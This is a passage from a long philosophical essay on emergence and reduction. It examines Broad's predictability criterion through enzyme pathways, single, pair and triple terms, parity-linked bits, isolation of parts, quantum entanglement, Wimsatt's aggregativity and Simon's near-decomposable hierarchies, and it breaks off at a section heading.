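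The instability is still new in a weaker sense. Looijen (1998), in *Holism and reductionism in biology and ecology*, accepts that wholes have properties their parts lack, both separately and in other combinations, but rejects the separate claim that nobody could deduce those properties. He also notes that the biologist Ernst Mayr, repeating Broad's definition in 1982, left out the clause that lets the predictor know the parts' proportions and arrangement. This omission makes the definition too easy to satisfy. A predictor who did not know the order in which the three enzymes act, or how much of each is present, could hardly say whether the pathway was stable, but this would have no bearing on whether its stability was emergent.

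*Are self-organizing biochemical networks emergent?* (Malaterre 2009) makes a related criticism of such claims about biochemistry, using a simple network model of how genes switch one another on and off. Each gene in the model is on or off, and a randomly chosen rule sets its next state from the states of K other genes. Stuart Kauffman's computer simulations suggested that these networks are orderly when K is at most 2 and much less orderly when it is higher. Many people called this threshold emergent. But in 1986 Bernard Derrida and Yves Pomeau derived it for a simplified version of the networks, and later proofs gave related results for the original version. Malaterre concludes that anyone who calls such a property emergent should have to prove that no derivation is possible.

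Malaterre's example counts against Boogerd and colleagues, even though his argument bears more directly on the vertical condition. They never denied that a network's behaviour follows from what its nodes do inside it, but a node's rule can be written down before there is any network. The rule gives the node's response to every combination of inputs, just as a full rate law gives an enzyme's response to every combination of concentrations.

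### Recreating the conditions of the original system

Boogerd and colleagues anticipated an objection of this kind. An enzyme's actual speed in a cell, and its sensitivity to each metabolite there, depend on the state of the whole cell. They call these component properties. An experimenter can reproduce them in a test tube by supplying each metabolite at its concentration in the cell. But then, they say, she has used information from the original system to set up the supposedly simpler one. She has reconstructed the enzyme's behaviour rather than predicted it, because she could choose the right concentrations only by knowing about the whole.

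This is a good reply to someone who measures an enzyme only under conditions copied from the cell. If she learns from the living pathway that the concentration of X2 is 1 and measures s at that concentration, she gets the right answer, but she has already consulted the whole she was trying to predict.

It does not work against someone who measures the full rate law, because she has no need to choose a concentration. She measures at many, and the equations tell her which ones the pathway will reach. Suppose she finds that

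v1 = X2⁴/(1 + X2⁴), v2 = X1 − 0.5X2 and v3 = 0.5X2.

These rate laws are again only an illustration, and they have the same sensitivities as before. The rate of enzyme 1 changes little with the first traces of X2, then rises steeply, and then levels off. In a steady state v1, v2 and v3 are equal, so X1 equals X2 and X2⁴/(1 + X2⁴) = X2/2. This equation has three solutions: 0, 1 and about 1.84. The slope s is 0 at the lowest, 1 at the middle one and about 0.16 at the highest. The pathway is stable only when s is below 0.5, so it can settle at the lowest or the highest level but not at the middle one. If X1 and X2 both start slightly above 1, they rise to about 1.84, and if they both start slightly below 1, they fall to 0.

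The predictor has now worked out that the pathway works as a switch, and where it switches, without ever having seen it. She needed to know the amounts of the enzymes and the fixed concentrations of X0 and X3, but these are part of the proportions and arrangement that Broad allowed her to know. Boogerd and colleagues describe the same method for modelling a cell on a computer. Modellers take a measured rate law for each reaction, start from initial concentrations and calculate all the later ones.

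More seriously, a rate law measured in a test tube may be wrong for the cell. *BioComplexity* (Bruggeman, Westerhoff and Boogerd 2002), an earlier paper by three of the same five people, gives two reasons. A cell is crowded with large molecules, which makes particular molecules associate more often than they would in a dilute solution. Enzymes may also pass a metabolite from one to the next without releasing it, which biochemists call channelling. Both are examples of surroundings unlike any that chemists had tried, which is what Broad had in mind in 1919. But the paper also cites computer models in which properties measured in vitro were enough to explain how some systems behave in living cells.

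Because of crowding and channelling, studying single enzymes in clean water is sometimes not enough, but studying simpler wholes may still be enough. A biochemist can add unrelated large molecules to the test tube to see what crowding does, and can put two enzymes together without the third to see whether they pass a metabolite between them. An effect meets the horizontal condition only if it is absent from every such mixture and appears only when all the parts are together. The three-enzyme pathway has no effect like this, though such an effect is logically possible.

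### Single, pair and triple terms

A simple piece of bookkeeping makes it clearer what such an effect would be. Let P be some measurable property of a whole with parts A, B and C, and suppose that it is zero when no parts are present. Then we can always write

P(ABC) = p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(AB) + p(AC) + p(BC) + p(ABC).

The single terms are the values for each part alone, so p(A) = P(A). A pair term is whatever a pair has beyond its single terms:

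p(AB) = P(AB) − P(A) − P(B).

The triple term is what remains after subtracting the other six:

p(ABC) = P(ABC) − P(AB) − P(AC) − P(BC) + P(A) + P(B) + P(C).

The expansion assumes nothing about nature, since the terms add up to P(ABC) by definition. A predictor who may study every smaller combination of the parts can find six of the seven terms. The formula for the seventh, the triple term, includes P(ABC), which she is trying to predict, so she has to get that term from somewhere else.

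The total weight of three grains of sand is the sum of their individual weights, so the pair and triple terms are all zero. For the gravitational energy of three bodies, the pair terms are not zero, but the triple term is. Broad described an ideal of "pure mechanism" in which the behaviour of any collection of particles follows from the influences of the particles "taken by pairs". Boogerd and colleagues are less strict and let the predictor use any combination smaller than the whole.

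A triple term does not by itself show that anything is emergent. Suppose three sheets of tinted glass each block half the light that reaches them, so that one sheet blocks 1/2 of the light, two block 3/4 and three block 7/8. Each single term is then 1/2, each pair term is −1/4, and the triple term is 7/8 − 9/4 + 3/2 = 1/8. Someone who assumed the triple term was zero would predict that three sheets block 3/4 of the light, the same as two. But anyone who knows that each sheet passes half the light that reaches it can calculate the correct 7/8 without testing three sheets. The pair and triple terms disappear if she instead measures the logarithm of the fraction of light that gets through, because the logarithms add from sheet to sheet.

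The size of the terms therefore depends both on what one measures and on how one divides the whole. *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (2024) develops the general mathematics of such expansions, which uses Möbius inversion. The method gives the contributions of the parts only relative to a chosen division of the whole, and the paper states that there are no universal criteria for a good division. The choice should reflect what is already known about the system and the property of interest.

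### Three bits with fixed parity

In the case of the tinted glass, the smaller combinations give a hint that the effects of the parts don't just add up, though in other cases they give none. Two sheets block less than twice as much light as one, so there is reason to doubt that a third would add the full amount it blocks alone.

Suppose three bits, each 0 or 1, always contain an even number of ones, and the four possible states (000, 011, 101 and 110) are equally likely. Each bit is then 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and any two bits show 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often. These frequencies are the same as for three independent fair bits, but here any two bits determine the third. *Computationally Tractable Pairwise Complexity Profile* (2012) uses this example to show what measurements on pairs can miss.

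In symbols, write x, y and z for the three bits, with +1 in place of 0 and −1 in place of 1. The product xyz is then +1 whenever the number of ones is even. The probability of each state is

(1 + c·xyz)/8,

with c = 1 for the bits described above. For three independent coins, c is 0 and each of the eight states has probability 1/8. If the number of ones is always odd, c is −1. Whatever c is, it disappears when we ignore one of the bits, because the two values of that bit contribute equal amounts with opposite signs. So someone who examines single bits and pairs can gather data for as long as she likes and learn nothing about c. She can't tell whether the three bits follow a strict rule, the opposite rule or no rule.

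*Information-theoretical analysis of the statistical dependencies among three variables* (2015) shows that this is the only way in which three binary variables can interact purely as a triple. *Nonparametric Maximum Entropy Estimation on Information Diagrams* (2016) explains that a group of any size can be made by taking independent random bits and adding one more that fixes the parity of them all. In a group of a hundred such bits, any ninety-nine look completely random.

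The example proves that complete knowledge of all the smaller combinations need not determine the whole, but not that any chemical compound or living cell is like this. Chemists and biologists can measure triple terms to find out whether a particular one is large.

### When a known law supplies the missing term

If three bits always contain an even number of ones, something must maintain that rule, such as an electronic component that reads the first two bits and sets the third to 1 exactly when they differ. An engineer who knows this component from other circuits, or can work out what it does from the transistors inside it, can predict the parity before anyone switches the device on. She gets the triple term from a law about how the component behaves, because the singles and pairs do not contain it.

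Such a law allows a prediction under two conditions. People must have been able to learn it without observing this kind of whole, and they must have some reason, apart from observing that whole, to think the law applies. The law of the tinted glass meets both conditions, because one or two sheets are enough to learn that each passes a fixed fraction of the light, and the enzymes' rate laws meet them too. The rule that the number of ones is even would fail the first condition, as Broad's law for silver chloride does, if people had discovered it only by watching those three bits.

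Laws about pairs can also supply triple terms. Gravity acts between two bodies at a time, but astronomers can calculate the moon's path under the pull of the earth and the sun by applying the law for pairs to all three bodies at once. That path is not the sum of the paths the moon would follow under each pull alone. Quantum theory did something similar for chemistry if it can explain the chemical bond, and Boogerd and colleagues acknowledge in a note that many people now believe it can. Physicists could test quantum theory on the light from single atoms, and they did not need to study water to discover it.

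## Whether a part in isolation is an objective notion

When physicists study the light from a single atom, the atom is never entirely isolated. The walls of its chamber give off heat radiation, and stray electric and magnetic fields reach it from outside. A critic of Broad's requirement can therefore ask what it means to know a part "in isolation".

1. A part is always in some surroundings, even if these are only a vacuum at a certain temperature.
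2. What the part does depends on its surroundings.
3. Investigators choose which surroundings to treat as neutral, and where the part ends and its surroundings begin.
4. So there is no fact about what a part does in isolation that is independent of their choices.
5. So whether a property is emergent also depends on their choices.

Several writers have each published part of this argument. In 1970 the biologist Richard Levins questioned whether some systems have obvious parts at all. Ten years later he and Richard Lewontin complained of a "reductionist myth of simplicity" that leads people to study parts in as much isolation as possible. Kaiser (2011), in *The Limits of Reductionism in the Life Sciences*, quotes this complaint, which is about a research method. Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, argues that anyone who hopes to rebuild a brain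 from its components must assume that the components' properties don't depend on the environment or on the act of taking the brain apart. He thinks this assumption is false.

Not all of these criticisms support step 4, and one common version conflicts with it. Someone who says a nerve cell behaves differently outside the brain assumes that it does something there.

### Which surroundings count as neutral

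Rhenium-187, a radioactive form of the metal rhenium, is a good example for the critic. In an ordinary piece of the metal, half of these nuclei decay in about 42 billion years. When physicists stripped the atoms of all their electrons, the half-life fell to about 33 years. The decay produces an electron, which in a stripped atom can settle into an empty place near the nucleus, and this makes the decay much easier. It isn't clear which figure is the half-life of the nucleus in isolation. The stripped nucleus is more nearly alone, but tables of isotopes usually give the 42-billion-year figure.

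The function in Broad's 1919 article, which Boogerd and colleagues quote at length, helps with such cases. In his symbols, it is

f_A(α₁, …, αₚ, σ_A, S_A),

where α₁ to αₚ are the atoms of a compound A, σ_A is its structure and S_A is the state of its surroundings. Suppose A combines with B and C to form a larger whole, X. To describe what A does inside X, Broad put B, C, the structure of X and the surroundings of X together and counted them all as S_A. Being inside the whole is then just one more value of S_A, like being in a test tube or in a vacuum.

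In this form, the objection is partly right. S_A must have some value, and the function does not single out any value as neutral. But once a chemist has picked a value, how A behaves at that value does not depend on her choice. Both half-lives are facts about rhenium, whichever one a table lists. The phrase "its half-life in isolation" is incomplete in the same way as "the boiling point of water", which has no definite value until someone specifies the pressure.

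Step 5 would still follow if the predictor could use only one value of S_A, because her success would then depend on which one she got. But Broad's clause about other wholes lets her use every value of S_A except those that the whole itself supplies. Sodium, for example, can be a soft metal, a vapour that glows yellow or a charged atom dissolved in water. She may study all three, so she doesn't have to decide which is sodium in isolation.

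Kaiser reaches a similar reading by looking at how biologists work. She takes studying a part in isolation to mean studying it detached from the system it belongs to, but not from everything else. She argues that hardly anyone studies parts in complete isolation, because that would reveal very little about how they interact. She also notes that explanations of how a protein folds usually take a certain temperature, acidity and salt concentration for granted. Whether the protein folds at a given temperature does not depend on whether biologists choose to mention that temperature.

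In physics there is sometimes a natural choice of neutral surroundings. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, propose two tests for whether something is a proper subsystem. First, we must be able to imagine turning off its interactions with everything else, either by moving the other things far away or by setting the strength of the interaction to zero. Second, with the interactions off, its own state must be enough to determine what it does next. A planet passes both tests. Moving another body ten times farther away cuts its pull on the planet to a hundredth, and as the other bodies are moved ever farther away, the planet's path approaches the one it would follow alone. The planet's behaviour "in isolation" is this limit, which does not depend on any choice astronomers make.

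Other parts have no useful limit of this kind. An enzyme that needs water stops working without it, so a biochemist who isolates the enzyme as completely as possible learns little about what it does in a cell. She has to choose a solution to study it in and report what the solution contains.

### Where a part ends

Investigators also have to decide what belongs to the part. In Carroll and Parola's example of a collection of moving particles, one could treat all the positions as one subsystem and all the momenta as another, but this fails the second test because nobody can predict where a particle will go from its position alone. A subsystem made up of a single particle's position and momentum passes. The laws of motion therefore rule out many possible divisions, though more than one may remain. For example, gas molecules and the atoms in them both pass the tests.

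Levins doubted that living things have clearly separable parts. Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, quotes Levins's division of systems into three kinds. In an aggregate system, the properties of the whole are statistics of the parts, such as an average. In a composed system, such as an engineer's circuit, the properties of the whole depend on how the parts are connected, but the parts can still "be completely specified by study in isolation". In an evolved system, the subsystems have developed together and "are not even obviously separable".

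Wimsatt's example of an electronic oscillator shows how well studying parts in isolation can work in a composed system. The oscillator contains a coil, a capacitor and a resistor, none of which oscillates alone. If the resistance is small, the current oscillates about 1/(2π√(LC)) times a second, where L is the coil's inductance and C is the capacitor's capacitance. An engineer who separately measures a coil at 0.01 henries and a capacitor at one millionth of a farad can predict that the circuit will oscillate about 1,600 times a second.

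Levins wrote that for evolved systems it "may be conceptually difficult" to decide which subsystems are relevant, which is a weaker claim than that no division is better than any other. Schierwagen goes further. Drawing on Robert Rosen's view that organisms cannot be taken apart without loss, he argues that analysis into parts does not apply where interactions are strong and nonlinear, meaning that effects are not proportional to causes. He also points out that one brain function may involve many structures, and that one structure may serve several functions. This is a good reason to distrust simple maps of the brain, but strong interaction alone does not blur the boundaries between parts. The earth and the moon pull strongly on each other, and the pull is not proportional to the distance between them, but they are still clearly separate objects.

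Ryan (2006), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, tries to find boundaries that don't depend on the observer. He thinks people usually draw a boundary where interactions are weakest, much as Herbert Simon recommended, but don't say so, which means nobody can criticise the choice. His alternative uses the scope and resolution of a description. The scope is the set of components and the period of time that the description covers. The resolution is the finest difference it records between two configurations. A satellite photograph of a forest has a wide scope and a coarse resolution, while a microscope picture of a leaf cell has a narrow scope and a fine resolution.

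Ryan counts a property as genuinely emergent if it is present in a description with a certain scope but in no description with the same resolution and a narrower scope. A difference in resolution alone is not enough, because anyone who has the fine description can blur it to get the coarse one.

His example is the Möbius strip, a band of paper given a half twist and joined at the ends. It has only one side, so a finger sliding along it reaches the reverse of its starting point without crossing an edge. Cutting out a section anywhere leaves an ordinary strip with two sides. The smallest scope that has one-sidedness is therefore the whole loop, whether one thinks of it as ten pieces or a thousand.

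Ryan supports this with the Euler characteristic, which is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. He divides the band into triangles, but rectangles make the counting easier. A closed band of n rectangles has 2n corners, 3n edges and n faces, which gives 0. With one rectangle missing, it has 2n corners, 3n − 2 edges and n − 1 faces, which gives 1. An untwisted ring also gives 0, so the Euler characteristic shows whether the loop is closed but not whether it is twisted.

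The example works better as an answer to the worry about boundaries than as an illustration of emergence in Broad's sense. At each joint, the upper side of one piece continues into either the upper or the lower side of the next. The band has one side exactly when the number of joints where the sides swap is odd. So anyone who knows the pieces and how they are joined can work out whether the band has one side, without having seen a Möbius strip.

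Ryan turns the idea into a procedure for finding a system's boundary. The observer lists the properties that characterise the system, finds the smallest scope that has each one, and combines those scopes. He says that the resulting boundary is not arbitrary, but concedes that the observer still decides which properties to list. This concession is much smaller than it may seem, because Broad's requirement was always about some particular property. Once someone has chosen which property to predict, the answer does not depend on the observer.

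The procedure finds the edge of the whole but doesn't settle how to divide what is inside. One solution is to make the division part of the question, as Hempel and Oppenheim did when they insisted on specifying the parts. Wimsatt does the same for properties that are mere aggregates. If three ideal amplifiers in a row multiply a signal by 2, 3 and 5, the row multiplies it by 30. Reordering the amplifiers, or treating the first two as one that multiplies by 6, doesn't change the result. This isn't true of every circuit, so Wimsatt says a property may be an aggregate under one division and not under another. It is an aggregate without qualification only if it is one under every physically possible division.

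Emergence without qualification could be defined similarly, so that a property is emergent only if nobody could deduce it under any division into proper subsystems. Ryan likewise reasons that if some division reveals a property in a narrower scope, anyone who assigned it to the wider scope was wrong. He admits that nobody can try every division in practice. This makes claims of emergence hard to establish, but their truth does not depend on which divisions people have tried.

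### Powers that appear only in company

Even when everyone agrees on the parts and the surroundings, the critic can ask which of a part's powers the predictor may know. Grelling saw that if the predictor may know all of them, every deduction becomes trivial, so someone has to decide which powers count.

*Kim on Emergence* (Shoemaker 2002) argues that emergence requires the smallest physical things to have two kinds of power. Manifest powers account for what these things do in ordinary circumstances, while latent powers take effect only when the things combine in certain special ways. On this account, someone predicting the whole from its parts should know the manifest powers but not the latent ones. This distinction does not depend on the predictor's preferences, because whether a given power of sodium ever takes effect outside salt is a fact about sodium.

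But a power can be latent without making anything emergent. A key cut for one lock opens no other, so its power to open a lock appears only when it is used with that lock. A locksmith who measures the key and the lock separately can still tell that the key will turn. The power is latent in Shoemaker's sense, or very nearly so, but it follows from the key's shape, which is manifest. Ryan thinks it is a mistake to assign the opening of the door to the key, because it belongs to the key and the lock together. He says the same of the smell of ammonia, which he takes to be a relation between the gas and the receptors in the nose. He may be right about what has the smell, but that would not help Broad's archangel work out what the smell is like.

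The predictor should therefore start with the manifest powers, and the question is whether the latent ones can be deduced from them. Shoemaker holds that the parts' manifest powers and their relations determine a structure that includes the latent powers. Even so, the latent powers might not be deducible, since the necessary law might be like Broad's law for silver chloride.

Carroll and Parola write an equation in which a particle could have a latent power of this kind. The particle's next state depends on its present state, its ordinary interactions with its neighbours, and an additional influence multiplied by a factor σ, which depends on the state of the whole system. Suppose σ is zero whenever only a few particles are present, but positive when a great many form something like a brain. Then physicists could study electrons in small groups forever without finding out what electrons do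 in brains. Carroll and Parola think everything physicists know about quantum field theory counts against such a factor, but they accept that it is logically possible. Whether σ behaves like this does not depend on how physicists define "electron" or "isolation".

Ryan has an argument that would make every wholly new emergent property unpredictable, whether or not the parts have latent powers. He says that predicting such a property requires nonlinear extrapolation from properties already observed. Many nonlinear extrapolations fit the same observations, and only an experiment can show which is right, by which time the property is no longer new. But the same reasoning would make the weight of a sand pile unpredictable, which nobody believes, since many curves fit the known weights of a hundred piles and give different weights for the next one. Scientists choose between extrapolations by using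 laws they have tested elsewhere.

### Two particles without separate states

Quantum mechanics raises a harder problem, because a particle can be far from everything else and still lack a complete state of its own. Suppose each of two particles gives the result 0 or 1 when a physicist measures it along a direction called z. Write |01⟩ for the state in which the first particle gives 0 and the second gives 1. The pair can also be in either of these states:

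Ψ₊ = (|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2 and Ψ₋ = (|01⟩ − |10⟩)/√2.

The probability of a result is the square of the number in front of it, so |01⟩ and |10⟩ are equally likely in both states. Each particle gives 0 half the time, and the two particles always give opposite results.

The physicist can also measure along another direction, x, where the possible results are + and −. The states with definite results along x are

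|+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2.

Solving these for |0⟩ and |1⟩ and substituting into the two states of the pair gives

Ψ₊ = (|++⟩ − |−−⟩)/√2 and Ψ₋ = (|−+⟩ − |+−⟩)/√2.

In Ψ₊ the results along x always agree, and in Ψ₋ they always differ. But in both states each particle alone gives + half the time, along x or any other direction. Quantum mechanics assigns each particle the same description in both states, an even mixture of 0 and 1, so no measurement on one particle alone can show which state the pair is in.

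Similarly, if a machine always makes two coins land the same way up, or always opposite ways up, each coin alone still shows heads half the time. But on any particular throw each coin has a definite face, and anyone who sees both faces knows whether they match. In standard quantum mechanics, the even mixture is the most complete description of either particle alone, and it omits no definite value like a coin's face. Complete descriptions of the two particles separately therefore do not determine the state of the pair.

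Particles are entangled when their joint state does not separate into a state for each particle. Moving them apart can turn off their interactions, as Carroll and Parola's test requires, but their correlations remain at any distance. Carroll and Parola say that an entangled system has no natural division into distinct parts with independent dynamics. "Isolated" can therefore mean either that a particle no longer interacts with the others or that it has a complete state of its own, and entangled particles can meet the first condition without meeting the second.

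The correlation is still not emergent in Broad's sense, because Broad lets the predictor know how the parts are related in the whole and use laws learned from other wholes. Suppose a physicist prepares the first particle in |+⟩ and the second in |1⟩, then applies an operation that flips the second particle whenever the first is 1. The result is Ψ₊. If she starts with the first particle in |−⟩ instead, the result is Ψ₋. The particles begin with separate states each time, and a physicist who has learned from other pairs how the operation works can predict the correlation before anyone measures it.

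In this example, "arrangement" can't mean only spatial arrangement, because Ψ₊ and Ψ₋ can have the same particles in the same places. If the arrangement is the joint state, it determines the correlation without further information about the parts, and giving it to the predictor comes close to telling her the answer. Giving her the pair's history instead avoids this problem, because she can know how the particles were prepared without knowing the resulting state.

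### How far a part's behaviour is independent of its context

Predicting the whole does not usually require parts that are completely independent of their surroundings. Independence over a wide range of surroundings, of the kind Broad described in 1919, is limited but objective. Experimenters can measure it by changing the surroundings while keeping the part the same, and recording whether the part's behaviour changes.

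Suppose an amplifier triples signals but can't put out more than 9 volts. An engineer tests it alone with signals from 0 to 3 volts and finds that it always triples them. She then connects it to another amplifier that feeds it 4 volts. If she recorded only that it triples signals, she predicts 12 volts and gets 9. If she recorded that it triples signals up to 3 volts, she knows that 4 volts is outside the range she tested. If she had tested it alone up to 5 volts, she would have correctly predicted 9. Wimsatt points out that no real amplifier is linear over the entire range that the ideal example assumes.

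Most importantly, the range of conditions that the predictor has tested needs to include those inside the whole. Calling that range "wide" does little to show this, since no common scale relates thirty degrees of temperature to two units of acidity. Many features of the surroundings can also vary together. If twenty features can each take two values, there are 1,048,576 combinations. An experimenter who starts from one combination and changes one feature at a time tests only 21 of them. As with the three bits of fixed parity, she could miss an effect that appears only when several features change together. The number of tests is no problem for Broad's predictor, who has complete knowledge, but a biologist who calls a protein's behaviour independent of context may have tried very few combinations.

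Even Broad's predictor may not observe the part in the kind of whole whose properties she is trying to predict. How much this limits her knowledge depends on how broadly one defines that kind. If it covers only a reaction vessel at exactly 21 degrees, she may study otherwise identical vessels at 20 and 22. If she finds rates of 10.0 and 10.4, and the rate changes smoothly with temperature, she can expect about 10.2 at 21. If the kind covers every living cell, the nearest surroundings she may study could be very different from those inside a cell, and she will need a law to extrapolate from one to the other.

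Isolation is therefore a matter of degree, and several of its critics and defenders treat it that way. Kaiser says that the more closely integrated a system's parts are, the less we learn about the system by studying them outside it. Schierwagen describes a scale from aggregates to fully integrated systems, although he thinks brains are too close to the integrated end for analysis into parts to work. The objection defeats a requirement that relies on a single neutral setting, but Broad's requirement doesn't rely on one. For Broad, the objection means only that anyone who claims a property is emergent has to state what the parts are, which surroundings the predictor may study and how broadly to define the excluded kind of whole. Whether the claim is true may depend on these choices, but once they are made, it is a matter of fact.

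A property is not emergent just because it appears in surroundings outside the tested range. Before anyone had measured the effect, theorists expected rhenium nuclei to decay much faster when stripped of their electrons. Physicists had tested the theory of nuclear decay on other nuclei, and it also covers nuclei without electrons.

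## Simon on systems whose parts are nearly independent

For a few properties, it makes no difference where or how anyone studies the parts. A steer weighs as much as all the pieces a butcher cuts from it. If several hundred pounds of meat go missing, Wimsatt remarks, the owner should blame the butcher, not emergence. In *Aggregativity* (1997), he set out four conditions that a property must meet to be a mere aggregate of the parts' properties:

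1. Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for equivalent ones, leaves the property unchanged.
2. Adding or removing parts changes at most its amount.
3. Taking the whole apart and putting it back together leaves it unchanged.
4. The parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing it.

Mass meets all four conditions, whether one divides the steer into joints, cells or atoms. Wimsatt could name only three other such properties: energy, momentum and net electric charge. Each has a conservation law. For these properties, the composition law doesn't depend on how the parts are arranged, so studying the parts in isolation loses nothing.

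Volume does not belong on the list. Fifty-eight grams of table salt take up about 27 cubic centimetres as a solid but add only about 19 when dissolved in a litre of water, because the charged atoms of the salt draw the water molecules closer together. This breaks the fourth condition, and it also breaks the third, since anyone who boils off the water and collects both ingredients gets the missing 8 cubic centimetres back. (Wimsatt writes that the salt water takes up less room than the water did before. That is true of a few salts in weak solution, such as magnesium sulphate, but not of table salt.) Yet the volume of a tank of salt water is the sum of the volumes of the jugs that filled it, so whether volume meets the conditions depends on how the system is divided.

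Wimsatt calls a property emergent if it fails any of the conditions, even after someone has explained it. Nearly every property is emergent in this sense. This is a much weaker sense than Broad's, because failing a condition shows only that the arrangement of the parts matters, and Broad allows his predictor to know the arrangement.

### Hierarchy and the two watchmakers

Herbert Simon studied systems in which the arrangement of the parts matters but the parts are still fairly independent. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that most complex systems are hierarchies, made of subsystems that are themselves made of smaller subsystems, down to some lowest level. For example, cells form tissues and tissues form organs, and a book has chapters, paragraphs and sentences. No part of such a hierarchy needs to control the others. The choice of lowest level is partly a matter of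 convenience, since an astronomer may treat a star as elementary and a biologist may do the same with a cell.

Simon explained why hierarchies are common with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it falls to pieces. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is assembling.

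Suppose that each time either man adds a part, there is one chance in a hundred that the telephone rings. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Teaching notes from MIT credit the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with pointing out that the calculation is faulty, though its answer is wrong by only a factor of two. The average number of steps needed to add n parts in a row without interruption is

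(0.99⁻ⁿ − 1)/0.01.

For Tempus, n is 1,000, and a watch takes about 2.3 million steps on average. For Hora, n is 10, and each unit takes about 10.6 steps. A watch requires 111 units, or about 1,170 steps, so Tempus needs close to 2,000 times as many steps as Hora. Simon counted only five steps for each of Hora's attempts, which is roughly the number he loses to an interruption, but nine attempts in ten succeed, and those take ten steps.

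Simon concluded that complex things evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms. He did not take the numbers seriously as biology, and the conclusion does not depend on them.

He also described a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A thief who can only test complete combinations will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500, because he can set one dial at a time. In a safe without this fault, as with the three bits of fixed parity, getting some of the parts right reveals nothing until all of them are right.

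### Four cubicles in two rooms

Simon used the parable of the watchmakers to explain how a whole might come to be made of stable units. He introduced near-decomposability to explain how those units behave inside it. A system is nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak compared with those inside them, though not negligible. According to Simon, each subsystem in such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, it depends only on their aggregate behavior, not on the details of what happens inside them.

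His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. A small version is enough to show how the propositions work. Room A contains cubicles A1 and A2, and room B contains B1 and B2. Heat passes between cubicles in the same room at a rate of 1 per hour for each degree of difference, and between matching cubicles in different rooms at 0.01. Writing A1 for the temperature of that cubicle, and so on,

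dA1/dt = (A2 − A1) + 0.01(B1 − A1),

and the other three equations have the same form. Any set of temperatures is a mixture of four patterns. Each pattern shrinks at its own rate, and one with a decay rate of λ falls to a fraction e^(−λt) of its size after t hours.

| Pattern | Decay rate, rooms linked at 0.01 | Decay rate, rooms linked at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all four cubicles | 0 | 0 |
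| Difference between the two rooms' averages | 0.02 | 2 |
| Difference between cubicles 1 and 2, same direction in both rooms | 2 | 2 |
| Difference between cubicles 1 and 2, opposite directions in the two rooms | 2.02 | 4 |

With good insulation between the rooms, temperature differences inside a room vanish about a hundred times as fast as the difference between the rooms. Suppose that in room A, cubicle A1 starts at 40 degrees and cubicle A2 at 20, while both cubicles in room B start at 10. After two hours, A1 and A2 are at about 29.8 and 29.4 degrees, and room B is at 10.4. Someone who had studied room A alone, as if it were perfectly insulated, would have predicted 30.2 and 29.8 for A1 and A2, each wrong by less than half a degree.

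After fifty hours, room A is at 23.7 degrees and room B at 16.3. The prediction for room A alone, 30 degrees, is much too high. The starting averages of the two rooms, 30 and 10 degrees, are enough to predict the correct temperatures. If both cubicles in room A had started at 30, the result would have been the same. This is Simon's second proposition, and it means that one thermometer in each room is now enough. The equation for the averages is exact in this building because every cubicle has an identical link to the other room, but it is usually only approximate.

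If heat passes between the rooms as easily as inside them, there is no longer a period in which each room has settled but the two still differ. After half an hour A1 is at 26.2 degrees, while the prediction for room A alone is 33.7. With the good insulation, the same prediction would have been wrong by about a tenth of a degree. The rooms can no longer be identified from the equations, because the cubicles form a ring of four equal links and one could just as well group A1 with B1.

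But the second building is no more emergent than the first. All the numbers in the table follow from the rates at which heat crosses two kinds of wall, which a physicist can measure in another building. The same was true of the enzyme pathway, whose parts were also strongly linked. When the links are strong, the physicist has to calculate the whole building at once instead of one room at a time, as she can when they are weak.

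### How weak the links must be

*Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) gave the general result behind the example. When the links between groups of variables approach zero but those inside the groups do not, the system behaves like a set of independent subsystems in the short run and like a much simpler system, with one variable for each subsystem, in the long run.

Hartfiel's *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (1996) describes the same effect in matrices of probabilities. Suppose an air molecule hops from cubicle to cubicle, and a matrix lists the chance of each hop. Repeatedly multiplying by this matrix gives the chances for two hops, then three, and so on. After fairly few multiplications, the rows in each room's block become nearly identical. The molecule is probably still in the room where it began, but its starting cubicle no longer affects where in the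 room it is likely to be.

A division can fail even when the links inside the parts are much stronger than the links between them. Suppose each room is a row of 100 cubicles instead of two, with the same rates as before, 1 between neighbours in a row and 0.01 between matching cubicles in different rooms. Each link inside a room is still a hundred times as strong as each link between rooms. But heat has to pass through 99 partitions to get from one end of a row to the other, so a difference between the two ends decays at a rate of only about 0.001. The difference between the rooms decays twenty times as fast, at 0.02. The rooms therefore reach the same average temperature long before either has settled, and one thermometer in each is not enough.

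Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, made this precise for systems that involve chance. He showed that the accuracy of the approximation depends on how strongly the groups affect one another and on properties of the groups themselves, including how strongly the parts within each group are connected. The long rows are weakly connected internally, so the theorem applies to them only if the links between the rooms are far weaker than 0.01.

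The original theorem covers only linear systems. In *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, however, Fisher (1963) proved similar results about the long-run behaviour of prices in one kind of nonlinear economic model.

Simon thought near-decomposability was rare among conceivable systems but common among real ones, and he gave a physical reason. Atoms can form only a limited number of strong bonds. An oxygen atom can form two, and when two oxygen atoms join, each uses both on the other, so only weaker attractions remain between molecules. Simon put typical strong bonds inside molecules at about 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole and hydrogen bonds, one of the weaker kinds, at about 10. Similarly, electrical forces are much stronger than gravity, but positive and negative charges mostly cancel inside small bodies, so gravity is the main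 force between planets and stars.

### A reductionist in principle and a holist in practice

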